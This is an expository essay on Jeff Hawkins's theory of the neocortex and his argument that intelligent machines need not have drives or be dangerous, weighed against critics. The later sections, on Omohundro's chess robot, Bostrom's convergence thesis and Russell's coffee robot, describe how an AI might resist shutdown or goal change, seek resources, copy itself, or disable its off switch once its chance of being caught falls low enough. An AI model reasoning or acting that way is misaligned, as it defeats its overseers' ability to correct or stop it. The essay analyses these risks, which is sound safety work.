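# Jeff Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines need not have drives, replicate or be dangerous

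## Who Jeff Hawkins is and what his theory of the brain says

Jeff Hawkins holds that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world and make predictions with it. He considers wanting, fearing and reproducing separate from intelligence, and says that in animals they come from older parts of the brain. So he argues that a machine with only intelligence will not want anything unless someone builds wants into it.

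Hawkins, born in New York State in 1957, is an American engineer who became known for his work on handheld computers and then turned to the theory of the brain. He argued in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, and again in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), that intelligent machines need not have drives or replicate, and so are unlikely to turn on people or run out of control. He bases this conclusion on a particular account of what brains do, and the way he arrived at that account influenced it considerably.

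### From Intel to Numenta

Hawkins graduated from Cornell in electrical engineering in 1979 and went to work for Intel. That September he read an article in *Scientific American* by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who complained that neuroscience had a great deal of data but no broad framework to interpret it. Hawkins decided to develop one. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007), he recalls the refusals that followed. Intel's chief scientist told him that nobody would work out how brains function within their lifetimes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned him down because its researchers wanted to build intelligent machines without thinking about brains, and he insisted on understanding brains first. Berkeley admitted him in 1986, and the head of its neurobiology group liked his sixty-page paper on the cortex. But graduate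 students there worked on their professors' projects, and no professor had a project like his.

So he went back to the computer industry, planning to stay for four years. He hoped that by then his ideas would have matured, the field would have opened up to theorists, and he would have earned some credibility and enough money to pay for his own research. It took fourteen years, during which he developed an early tablet computer, the GridPad, founded Palm Computing in 1992, designed the PalmPilot, and left in 1998 to start Handspring, which made the Treo smartphone. In August 2002 he opened the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a small centre for theories of the neocortex that later moved to Berkeley. In 2005, with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, he founded Numenta, whose first aim was to explain how the neocortex works and whose second was to apply the answer to machines.

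Hawkins never really settled his quarrel with MIT. He thought that artificial intelligence had gone wrong by defining intelligence as intelligent behaviour. In a Montreal lecture covered by the McGill Reporter's *BrainPilot* (2003), he argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was no more impressive than a calculator because it played well without understanding what it was doing. In his view, intelligence goes on inside a system, and one has to study the brain to find out what it is.

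### The neocortex and the old brain

Hawkins credits the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, with nearly everything people count as intelligence, including seeing, hearing, language, mathematics and planning. The human neocortex makes up about 70 percent of the brain's volume. Flattened out, it would be about the size of a dinner napkin and about 2.5 millimetres thick.

He calls the rest the old brain. It includes the brain stem, which controls breathing and digestion, and the amygdala, parts of which produce different kinds of aggression. Hawkins and Blakeslee also attribute hunger, sex, the emotions and much of ordinary movement, such as standing and walking, to the old brain. A crocodile has roughly these parts and no proper neocortex, yet it hunts, finds its way around and cares for its young.

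In the 2021 book Hawkins compares the two parts to roommates with separate agendas who have to cooperate to get anything done. His standard example is holding one's breath. The neocortex lets a person decide to do this, but the brain stem takes over again once the body needs oxygen. He repeats the example in *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview by Guy Kawasaki, where he concedes that "reptilian brain" is a misnomer and has fallen out of favour, though he still divides the brain the same way.

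Hawkins's division between the neocortex and the rest of the brain is also not strict. In 2004 he already gave two structures outside the neocortex, the thalamus and the hippocampus, important roles in intelligence, and he agreed that the brain stem, the basal ganglia and the amygdala matter to how a human neocortex functions. He defended the division by saying that he had no interest in building humans. "Being human and being intelligent are separate matters," he wrote, and he argued that an intelligent machine could do without hunger, sexual urges or emotions.

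The two books place different emphasis on how much the neocortex controls the body. Hawkins and Blakeslee wrote that the human cortex had taken over most of the control of movement, which is why damage to the motor cortex paralyses a person but may leave a rat with no noticeable deficit. Seventeen years later, Hawkins stressed that no cell in the neocortex connects directly to a muscle, so it must act through older structures. Both statements can be true, because the signals travel through the spinal cord, but the second makes the neocortex's control seem much weaker.

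### One procedure for everything

Hawkins thinks intelligence is a single thing that an engineer could isolate in the brain and copy. He bases this on the work of Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, who proposed in a 1978 essay that every part of the neocortex carries out the same basic operation. On this view, regions differ only in what they connect to. A region that receives signals from the eyes produces vision, and the same tissue would produce hearing if it received signals from the ears.

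Mountcastle thought the basic unit that carries out this procedure was the cortical column, which covers about one square millimetre and runs through the full depth of the neocortex. A human neocortex has roughly 150,000 columns of this size. Most have no visible borders, so researchers identify them by how their cells respond. The cells in one column all react to the same patch of skin or the same part of the retina, and the cells in a neighbouring column react to a different one.

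Hawkins gives several reasons for believing this:

- The detailed circuits look much alike in regions that handle vision, touch and language. Two silicon chips with nearly identical layouts, he argues, would presumably do nearly identical jobs.
- The human neocortex grew quickly, over a few million years. He thinks that is too short a time for evolution to have invented many new abilities one by one, and ample time for it to have made more copies of something that already worked.
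- Regions can change jobs. In people blind from birth, the part of the cortex that would normally serve vision takes part in reading braille by touch. When experimenters rerouted the optic signals of newborn ferrets to the region that normally serves hearing, the animals developed working visual pathways there.
- People learn to do things for which evolution cannot have prepared them, such as programming computers. Hawkins finds this the most compelling point of all.

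This evidence does not prove the proposal, which Hawkins acknowledges is still somewhat controversial. Regions of cortex differ in thickness, cell density and the types of cell they contain, and the primary visual area has extra subdivisions in one of its layers. Mountcastle attributed such differences to what each region is connected to. The braille evidence shows that visual cortex can take on other work. It is natural to infer that it does this work by the same procedure it uses for vision, but the evidence does not establish that.

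The proposal supports Hawkins's argument about machines because, if one procedure underlies all of intelligence, builders can copy it and leave out the rest of the animal. They can also feed it whatever signals they like. Hawkins and Blakeslee saw no reason for intelligent machines to share human senses, let alone human appetites.

### The doorknob that moved

Mountcastle did not say what the common procedure was. Hawkins's candidate was prediction, and he called the resulting theory the memory-prediction framework.

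Hawkins gives the example of a front door whose knob is moved an inch to one side while the owner is out. The owner reaches for the knob and notices at once that something is off. The owner would also notice a heavier door, a squeaking hinge, a new window or any of a thousand other changes. The brain is too slow to check the door's properties one by one in that time. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to fire and reset, so in half a second a signal can pass through a chain of only about a hundred neurons. Hawkins proposes that the neocortex already holds a memory of the door and uses it to predict, all at once, what the owner will feel, see and hear.

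Hawkins describes prediction as a physical process in which the neurons that respond to the feel of the doorknob become active before the hand touches it. Input from the senses then meets the expectation coming down from higher regions of the cortex. If the two match, the person walks in without thinking about the knob. A mismatch draws attention to it.

For this to work, the memory has to store sequences, since one event leads to the next, and recall a whole pattern from a part of it. It must also store patterns in a form that stays the same when details change, which Hawkins calls an invariant representation. People recognise a tune in any key because they remember the steps between the notes, not the notes. To predict the next note, the brain combines the stored step with the note it has just heard. If the last note was C and the next step is a major third up, the brain predicts E.

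Hawkins acknowledged that several earlier scientists had written about prediction, but he made a stronger claim than they did, that prediction is the primary function of the neocortex and the foundation of intelligence. He treated behaviour as a by-product. For example, a person listening to a talk in the dark can understand it without doing anything visible. The doorknob example is strong evidence that brains carry detailed expectations, but it cannot by itself show that everything else the cortex does follows from them.

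In this theory, wanting comes from outside the neocortex. Another of the 2004 examples describes a hungry rat exploring a maze for the first time, using the movements and the hunger that its old brain provides. Its neocortex stores what happens. On the next visit the rat recognises a corner, recalls that cheese lay to the right, and turns right. The neocortex has added foresight to the hunger and movements that were already there. Hawkins and Blakeslee add that the human cortex also directs movement. It predicts seeing the arm move, and the prediction itself causes the commands that move the arm.

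By 2021 Hawkins had dropped the name "memory-prediction framework". He said instead that the neocortex learns a model of the world and uses it to make predictions, because "model" describes what it learns more precisely. A model of a stapler includes how it looks and feels, how the top moves relative to the bottom, and what comes out when someone presses it.

### A thousand brains that vote

The older framework did not explain what a single column does. In 2004 Hawkins still described the cortex mainly as a hierarchy, in which low regions pick out edges and small details and only the higher ones respond to whole objects such as faces. In the Thousand Brains theory, which grew out of an idea he and his colleagues had in 2016, every column learns complete models of objects by itself.

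It does so with what Hawkins calls reference frames. A reference frame fixes where each part of an object lies in relation to the others, much as grid lines do for places on a town map. The idea is based on grid cells, neurons in a neighbouring part of the brain that represent where an animal is in its surroundings. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, proposed that similar cells exist in every column of the neocortex, where they track, for example, the position of a fingertip on a cup. They had evidence that the neocortex may contain such cells, but their presence in every column was a hypothesis.

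A column might receive signals from one fingertip as it moves over a coffee cup. One layer of cells registers what the finger feels, perhaps a curved edge. Another layer represents where on the cup the finger is, and updates that location as the finger moves. The column links each feature to its location. A third layer pools these pairs over several touches and settles into a steady pattern that stands for "cup". The column can therefore learn an object much larger than the patch of skin it serves. Movement is part of this process from the start, and *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) notes that every column examined so far appears to have an output to structures that control movement.

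A single touch is usually ambiguous. A curved edge could belong to a cup, a bowl or a glass, and one column alone would need several movements to rule out the others. But a hand has many fingertips, and each sends input to its own columns. Long-range connections let these columns combine their information and settle on the one object that fits all of their inputs, a process Hawkins calls voting. According to a summary in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026), the columns can agree after one or a few sensations. At a meeting described in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), other researchers asked whether voting would require many inhibitory connections to silence the losing columns. Hawkins agreed that it needs some, but said that the columns converge surprisingly fast and that sparse activity keeps the number down.

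So the brain has thousands of models of a coffee cup, some built from touch and others from sight or sound, and the vote explains why a person perceives only one cup. The theory is named for these thousands of models of a single thing. Hawkins told Kawasaki that a title with 150,000 brains in it would have been awkward to say. The 2025 paper extends the theory to the thalamus and to objects made up of other objects, and Numenta's successor, the Thousand Brains Project, has written software based on these ideas.

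### Intelligence, drives and goals

Hawkins's argument about machines depends on separating several things that people tend to merge when they talk about minds. He uses "intelligence" to mean learning and using a world model, a learned internal representation of how things are and behave. The rat's knowledge that cheese lies to the right is a small part of its world model. A drive is a standing push towards some outcome, such as staying alive, eating or reproducing. The rat's hunger is a drive. When Hawkins and Blakeslee list what intelligent machines will lack, most of the items are drives or emotions: fear, paranoia, desire, personal ambition, appetites.

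Writers on the risks of AI more often speak of goals, which they divide into final and instrumental. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Deep Blue, the machine Hawkins would not call intelligent, had the final goal of winning at chess, though it had nothing like hunger or ambition. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when Deep Blue tried to capture its opponent's queen to win the game.

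## 2004 to 2008: intelligent machines as tools, and no intelligence explosion

Hawkins turned to machines in the last chapter of *On Intelligence*, after setting out his theory of the neocortex. According to *Chapter 8*, a page of computer science lecture notes from Montana State University, he asked, in order, whether people can build intelligent machines, whether they should, why they would want to, and when it might happen. His case for safety is part of his answer to the second question, but it depends on the kind of machine he described in answering the first.

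### A cortex without the rest of the animal

"Yes, we can build intelligent machines," Hawkins wrote, which was a bold claim in 2004. An article in Skeptic magazine quotes the line just after a remark that even ardent advocates of AI admit to total failure so far. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was friendlier in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence* (2004). He called Hawkins's book excellent but doubted that engineers could simply move the brain's procedure into software.

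Hawkins expected intelligent machines that would neither act like people nor interact with them in human ways. Builders would start with a set of senses and connect them to a memory that works on the same principles as the cortex. They would then train the memory rather than write in the facts and rules of the world by hand as AI researchers had tried to do for decades.

*On Intelligence, Part Two* (2015), by a blogger who worked as an industrial electrician for forty years, summarizes the chapter's account of training. A new machine would know as little as a newborn baby, and people would have to teach it patiently for years. Eventually it could start to teach itself, and from then on it could take in information at high speed.

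Hawkins also considered whether the hardware was feasible. He and Blakeslee assumed that the cortex has 32 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that two bits of memory could represent each one. The total is 8 trillion bytes, the capacity of about eighty ordinary computer hard drives in 2004. Hawkins thought the wiring would be harder than the memory, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and a chip has no room for so many separate wires. He suggested letting many connections share one fast wire, as telephone calls share a line.

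### Machines running amok

In discussing whether people should build intelligent machines, Hawkins went through people's fears about them. One is that robots will make more robots. He replied that an intelligent machine need not replicate and that computers cannot copy themselves, a point he emphasized much more after 2014. People also fear that intelligent machines could threaten whole populations as nuclear weapons do, give enormous power to a small group with bad intentions, or be malevolent themselves. Hawkins flatly denied that the machines could be malevolent.

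Hawkins thought this last fear came from treating intelligence and human mentality as the same thing. People hate being enslaved, so they expect intelligent machines to resent it too. Intelligent people have tried to take over the world, so intelligent machines will presumably try as well. "But these fears rest on a false analogy," he wrote. The conquerors had an old brain as well as a neocortex, and Hawkins held that the old brain supplied the fear, paranoia and desire. A machine that copies only the neocortex would be a tool, with no ambition and no wish for wealth or recognition. It would have nothing like human emotion unless its builders went to great trouble to add it.

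This works well against the argument Hawkins was attacking. The clever people who seized power were also ambitious and afraid, and ambition and fear may have driven them, so their example does not show that clever machines would do the same. But to show that the machines are safe, Hawkins also needed to show that a machine without human emotions would have no other reason to do harm, and he does not argue for this in the chapter.

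The electrician complained that Hawkins offered no evidence and "just asserts it". That is unfair as far as human emotions go, since Hawkins had spent much of the book on what the cortex and other parts of the brain do. The electrician made a better objection in the same post, that the neocortex is very adaptable and deceit is one of its adaptations, which even chimpanzees use routinely. If so, the ability to deceive comes with the part of the brain that Hawkins wanted to copy. This is plausible because a world model that covers people will also cover what they are likely to believe when told something false. Hawkins could fairly reply that a machine able to deceive still needs a reason to do it. But then the machine's safety depends entirely on what reasons it has, and a list of the emotions it lacks does not establish what those reasons are.

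Hawkins's argument about drives does not address the fear that small groups with bad intentions will use intelligent machines. A machine without drives will serve a malevolent owner as readily as a kind one, and arguably more readily than a human accomplice, who may get frightened or have second thoughts. Hawkins accepted that society might one day have to restrict what people do with intelligent machines, but he thought that was a long way off. He expected the ethical questions to be easier than those about genetics and nuclear technology.

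### What the machines would be for

For the near term Hawkins expected better speech recognition, better machine vision and smart cars. In the longer run he thought intelligent machines would outdo people in four respects:

- **Speed.** He expected silicon to run about a million times faster than neurons.
- **Capacity.** Builders could give a machine more layers of cortex than a person has, or denser ones.
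- **Replicability.** Each human brain has to learn everything from the beginning, which takes decades. Once people have trained one machine, they can copy what it has learned into as many others as they like.
- **Senses.** A machine could receive signals from weather sensors all over the globe, and learn to recognise storms and fronts the way a person recognises objects.

Hawkins thought intelligent machines would be most useful for work that people find boring or for which their senses are inadequate, and that such work has little emotional content. This helps explain why he found it natural to think of the machines as tools. The weather machine receives measurements and produces forecasts, and ambition has no obvious use in that task.

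But Hawkins also warned that nobody can foresee what a new technology will be for. People first use it to replace something older, as cars replaced the horse and buggy and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and only later find uses that the old technology could never have had. The electrician accepted this and used it as an objection. Intelligent machines would surely also take over the jobs that computers already did, which by 2015 included trading shares, helping to run large companies, police work and air defence. In jobs like these a machine has to do more than predict. Even Hawkins's smart car has to choose between braking and swerving, and a perfect forecast of both outcomes does not settle which is better. Someone has to supply that preference, and the chapter does not explain how.

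Hawkins believed that researchers were getting close to finding the cortex's procedure and would probably do so within five or ten years.

### McCluskey's objection

One of the earliest objections came from Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator interested in AI, who reviewed the book on his Bayesian Investor Blog on 1 April 2005. He thought Hawkins had strong arguments that prediction matters more to intelligence than most experts realised, and he had not seen a better theory of the hippocampus. But the section on risk disturbed him because, as far as he could tell, Hawkins had decided that an AI was unlikely to have human motives and had then stopped thinking about the subject.

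McCluskey pointed out that human motives are only a small part of what a machine might have. Rule them out, and a wide variety of other goals remains, many of them just as dangerous. He gave no example, but the electrician's post of 2015 has one. People instruct a worldwide network of machines to save the planet from global warming, and the machines find that the most expedient way is to exterminate humanity. Nobody in this story has given a machine anger or ambition. The machines have a final goal that people chose for them, and the harm comes from how they pursue it. (From 2008 onwards other writers argued that almost any final goal gives a capable machine some of the same dangerous instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.)

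Hawkins could answer this for machines that only predict, because a weather machine built on his plan has no goal to pursue in the world. He had much less to say about machines that act. The rat in his maze remembered where the cheese was, but it went there because it was hungry. If a machine that acts has no old brain, something else has to do what hunger did for the rat. McCluskey rightly complained that the book does not make clear what goals Hawkins's approach would build into the software.

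McCluskey's second point was about evolutionary programming, in which a programmer generates many variants of a program, keeps the ones that score best, changes them slightly at random, and repeats this many times. He thought this would select for something resembling a survival instinct. He also thought that with many approaches to AI, nobody could guarantee obedience.

Hawkins could fairly have answered that he wanted to work out one procedure and copy it, not evolve machines. McCluskey also did not mention that selection favours self-protection only where a program's behaviour can affect whether the programmer keeps it, for instance by interfering with the scoring or by making copies of itself elsewhere. If a program's score depends only on how well it sorts photographs, the best sorter survives without doing anything to protect itself. Even so, the objection shows that Hawkins's argument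 applied at best to machines built his way, though he wrote about intelligent machines in general.

McCluskey added finally, and more tentatively, that it was "easy to imagine" Hawkins having to build in goals other than obedience to get his system to learn at all. He compared it with NARS, a reasoning system designed by the computer scientist Pei Wang, in which it seemed natural for an AI to have no goals that conflict with obedience. Hawkins's approach seemed to him about as powerful, but more likely to tempt its designers to add other goals.

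The book does fairly well on learning by prediction. Such learning needs a way to measure error and a rule for changing the memory, but neither is a goal in the sense that worried McCluskey, because neither gives the machine a reason to change anything outside itself. Language models have since learned a great deal by predicting the next piece of text. The difficulty returns when a machine has to collect its own experience, because something must then determine where it looks and what it tries next. The rat had its old brain for that, and a machine that explores would need some substitute. Hawkins did not say what the substitute would be, so McCluskey could not know whether it was safe. McCluskey concluded that if this was how much care Hawkins was taking over his "tools", he hoped Hawkins would fail.

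### The 2008 answer on the singularity

McCluskey worried about what an intelligent machine might want. Another worry is how quickly such machines might improve. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". By the 2000s people more often spoke of the singularity, a supposed point after which technology changes faster than anyone can follow.

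In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Its editors were skeptical, and their opening editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, takes its title from a joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". The magazine also asked ten scientists and technologists, including Hawkins, for their views. According to a blogger's guide to the issue, *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008), only three of the ten expected a singularity within seventy years.

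In *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), Hawkins defined the singularity as intelligent machines designing intelligent machines in such a way that they become extremely intelligent in a short time. He said that a singularity of this kind would never happen. He held that intelligence is "largely defined by experience and training" and only partly by the size of a brain and the procedure it runs.

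Hawkins expected intelligent machines to be creative and to use language, and he thought some would be self-aware. He also said that people would build machines more intelligent than humans and that "this might happen quickly", but he ruled out runaway growth.

Most of the other sceptics on the panel gave less to work with. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, admitted that he did not know why he doubted it. Hawkins gave a reason that one can check. Spelled out, it goes like this:

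1. A new machine knows nothing, however good its design is.
2. It becomes an expert in a field the way a person does, by training in that field.
3. Training takes time, and a better design does not remove the need for it.
4. So a machine that designs a better machine has only produced a more gifted beginner, and intelligence cannot shoot upward from one design to the next.

Hawkins also argued that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and that these are always limited. He asked readers to imagine a computer that could design computers faster than itself. He said it would speed up progress for a while but would eventually run into the same limits on size and speed that human engineers face, so "we'd just get there a bit faster."

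The argument about resources is correct that nothing physical grows for ever, but Good's explosion only has to carry machines far beyond people before it stops. Hawkins gave no reason to think that the limits lie near the human level. Arriving "a bit faster" may also matter most, since people would then have less time to find out what is wrong with one generation of machines before the next arrives.

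### Training one machine and copying it

The argument from training is more interesting, but Hawkins weakens it in his own book by claiming replicability as one of the four advantages of intelligent machines. If an engineer takes ten years to train, a thousand engineers need ten thousand years of training in total. A thousand machines that each have the same expertise would need only ten years of training, plus the time it takes to copy some files, because only the first machine has to be trained. So the need for training does not prevent a very sudden increase in the amount of expert work that machines do, including the design of machines.

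Copying does not fully answer the argument, though, because a new design may not be able to use the old machine's memory and would then have to be trained from the beginning. Suppose that designing a new generation takes two years and training it takes three, so that a generation arrives every five years. If thousands of copies of the current machine share the design work and finish it in a month, the interval drops to a little over three years, and adding more copies cannot bring it below three. On these numbers, Hawkins is right that machines will not get dramatically smarter in a matter of weeks.

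Even then, Hawkins has shown less than he claimed. If each generation is better than the last by the same factor, growth is still exponential, with a fixed minimum time for each step. That minimum stays fixed only if nobody finds a way to train machines faster. Training time depends on how fast the hardware runs, how much experience the machine needs to learn something, and how quickly that experience arrives. Machines that do research could work on all three.

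A machine that ran a million times faster than a brain, the figure Hawkins gives, could go through twenty years of experience in about ten and a half minutes if the experience reached it that quickly. Text and recordings can arrive that fast, but a winter's weather and the results of a five-year medical trial cannot. Copies of a machine could avoid part of this delay by dividing up the learning. A thousand cars can collect a thousand years of driving in one year, and every car benefits if engineers can combine what the cars have learned. The argument from training is therefore strongest in fields where knowledge comes from slow events that have to happen one after another. Designing better AI software is not obviously such a field, although testing a new design can still require a long and expensive training run.

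By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. So machines now help design machines, as in the definition Hawkins gave in 2008, though they do not yet do it alone.

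## 2008 to 2019: why almost any goal may bring a reason to survive

On 3 March 2008, three months before IEEE Spectrum printed Hawkins's remarks on the singularity, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a talk in Memphis about a chess-playing robot. McCluskey had complained three years earlier that ruling out human motives still leaves plenty of other dangerous goals. Omohundro went further, arguing that nearly any goal makes it useful for a machine to stay running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal.

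### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the AGI-08 conference. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is an approved transcript of his talk there. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. The definition covered any goal and any design, including neural networks and logic. His example is a robot that values only winning at chess. It has the same final goal as Deep Blue, but it can also reason about the world beyond the board, including the plug that powers it.

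The robot predicts how many games it will win from each action it could take, and picks the action that leads to the most wins. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to keep people from unplugging it. Omohundro took this further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, because its goal counts only chess games.

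Other tendencies follow in the same way:

- **Resources.** More computing power allows a deeper search for good moves, and money buys chess books and tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks are ways to get both.
- **Efficiency and self-improvement.** A better search method costs effort once and wins extra games from then on. Omohundro doubted that locking a machine out of its own code would prevent this, because a capable machine would treat the lock as one more problem to solve.
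- **Keeping the goal.** Suppose the owner wants the robot to value checkers as well. The changed robot would play less chess, and the present robot judges the change by the goal it has now. So it has a reason to resist.
- **Copying.** Several robots can win more games than one, and if they are in different places, an accident to one of them matters less.

Hawkins's claim that an intelligent machine need not replicate concerns whether it has the ability or the urge to copy itself. Omohundro considered whether it would have a reason to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that a system that can play more chess by making copies of itself should try to make them. A machine could have that reason and lack the means, but Hawkins himself listed easy copying of what a machine has learned among the advantages of intelligent machines, so the means may not be far away.

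Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". All of them are instrumental goals.

The shakiest part of the paper is Omohundro's claim that machines would come to maximise expected utility as they improve themselves. This means scoring every outcome, weighting each score by its probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. He argued that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, paying for petrol without ending up better off. He thought a machine that examined itself would find and remove such inconsistencies.

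*AI prediction case study 5* objects that Omohundro counts people who seek self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, but does not count the many who reject high-powered careers as evidence against it. This objection is fair for self-improvement, but it weakens the argument about the plug much less. The robot can have somewhat inconsistent preferences and still resist being unplugged, as long as it prefers a future with more chess to one with less and understands that losing power leads to less.

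### Bostrom starts where Hawkins does

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, begins by rejecting the assumption that an intelligent machine will have human motives, as Hawkins had in 2004. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women, which assumed that aliens would share human sexual tastes. Bostrom thought that an AI's motives could be even less human than an alien's, because the alien would have evolved. The AI need not care about food, injury, offspring or its reputation. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island, or to calculate the digits of pi.

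Most of that is consistent with Hawkins's argument. Bostrom developed it into what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other.

Bostrom found some support in David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. The hungry rat in Hawkins's maze fits this view well. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. He argued that even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still fail to grasp them. He also claimed only that the combinations are possible, not that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they had in mind.

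Bostrom's and Hawkins's definitions of intelligence differ less than they first appear to. Bostrom meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and Hawkins's account of the neocortex also covers prediction and planning.

Hawkins and Bostrom drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same premise. Hawkins reasoned that an intelligent machine will be a harmless tool because intelligence brings no wants with it. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence brings no good wants either. If someone gives a machine a foolish goal, making the machine cleverer will not improve the goal, only the machine's ability to achieve it. Each conclusion follows if one grants a further assumption, which for Hawkins was that the machine has no final goal and for Bostrom that it has one of some kind.

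Bostrom then added the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He named five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The list resembles Omohundro's, but Bostrom was more careful about when each item applies.

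Self-preservation requires a goal that extends into the future and an agent that can further that goal by continuing to exist. Bostrom said that designers might build machines that place no value on survival for its own sake, but that under a fairly wide range of conditions such machines would still value it as a means. He also thought that survival might matter less to software than keeping its goal, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another continues with the same goal.

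Becoming more intelligent is useful only if the benefit outweighs the resources it takes. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for more knowledge. Better technology also doesn't help an agent if developing it would take more resources than the agent could ever gain from it.

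Bostrom made a bolder claim about resources. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, may not stop when it has made them. It can never be perfectly certain that it counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine has a reason to continue if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. If each check carried even a small penalty, the machine would stop once another check was worth less than the penalty. Bostrom acknowledged that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot easily get resources or that face powerful competitors.

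These qualifications leave a gap between a thing being useful and a machine actually pursuing it. Money would be useful to almost everyone, yet most people do not rob banks, partly because they have other values and partly because they would probably go to prison. To get from "useful" to "likely", Bostrom needs to say something about the rest of the machine's goals and about what it can get away with. (From 2021 onwards researchers tried to settle the matter with theorems, which philosophers then criticised.)

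### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrated the argument with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (*Scientific American*, 2016), he argued that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and that this self-preservation is "not innate, nor is it something introduced by humans". *The shutdown problem* quotes a short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell later wrote a book about the problem, *Human Compatible* (2019).

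Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot assigns a value of 1 to delivered coffee and 0 to no coffee, and that there is a 0.1 chance someone switches it off before it gets back. Disabling the switch prevents this but reduces the value by 0.01, perhaps because it takes a little time.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

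So a robot that chooses the higher number disables the switch. The calculation includes no fear of death and no value for staying alive. The robot does need to know that pressing the switch stops it and that a stopped robot delivers no coffee. A Hawkins machine would learn ordinary facts like these as part of its world model. A robot with a poor world model might leave its switch alone because it had not learned what the switch does.

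The robot gains by disabling the switch only when the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the value of the coffee, exceeds the cost of disabling it. With these figures, it would leave the switch alone if the chance of a shutdown were below 0.01 or the cost were above 0.1. Russell sometimes put the point more strongly. In a 2019 online argument reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot with a button that switches off the human who might switch it off, and said the robot would press the button however small the risk of being switched off. That is true only if pressing the button has no cost, because with any cost the robot would ignore a small enough risk.

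Russell was arguing with Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Both had written that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which is very close to Hawkins's position. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He was right about a single errand, because disabling the switch then gains the robot nothing and still carries a penalty of 0.01. But a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied always has another cup to fetch, so it still has a reason to protect itself.

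Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. Suppose the owner has a 0.2 chance of noticing the robot tampering with its switch and unplugging it at the wall. Tampering is then worth 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, which is less than the 0.9 from leaving the switch alone, so the robot does not tamper. The risk of being caught is probably the best reason to expect weak machines to behave well. It gives little reassurance about strong ones, because if the robot becomes skilled enough to bring the chance of discovery below 0.09, tampering becomes the better choice again. Until then, its owner would have seen only good behaviour.

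LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be remarkably stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, which he compared to building a car without brakes. The calculation partly supports him, since a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch reduces the value of disabling it to only 0.49. But the robot may have other ways to get the same result, such as locking the kitchen door behind it, and the designers would need a penalty for each one. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions to list, and that companies would have strong reasons to sell their machines before the list was good enough.

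LeCun pointed out that people do correct bad objectives, and said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right up to a point. Facebook could replace the objective because its software had no way to prevent that. They disagreed about whether a more capable machine would let people correct its objective.

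### What makes the result go away

A machine with no preference about what happens has no reason to touch its switch. Hawkins's weather machine has no such preference. If it were given the coffee errand, it would predict that the coffee arrives with probability 0.9 if nobody touches the switch and with certainty if somebody disables it, but it would not act on either prediction. The same holds if a designer gives both outcomes equal value, because disabling the switch then has a downside and no benefit. But a machine that fetches coffee needs a preference from somewhere, as Hawkins's smart car did.

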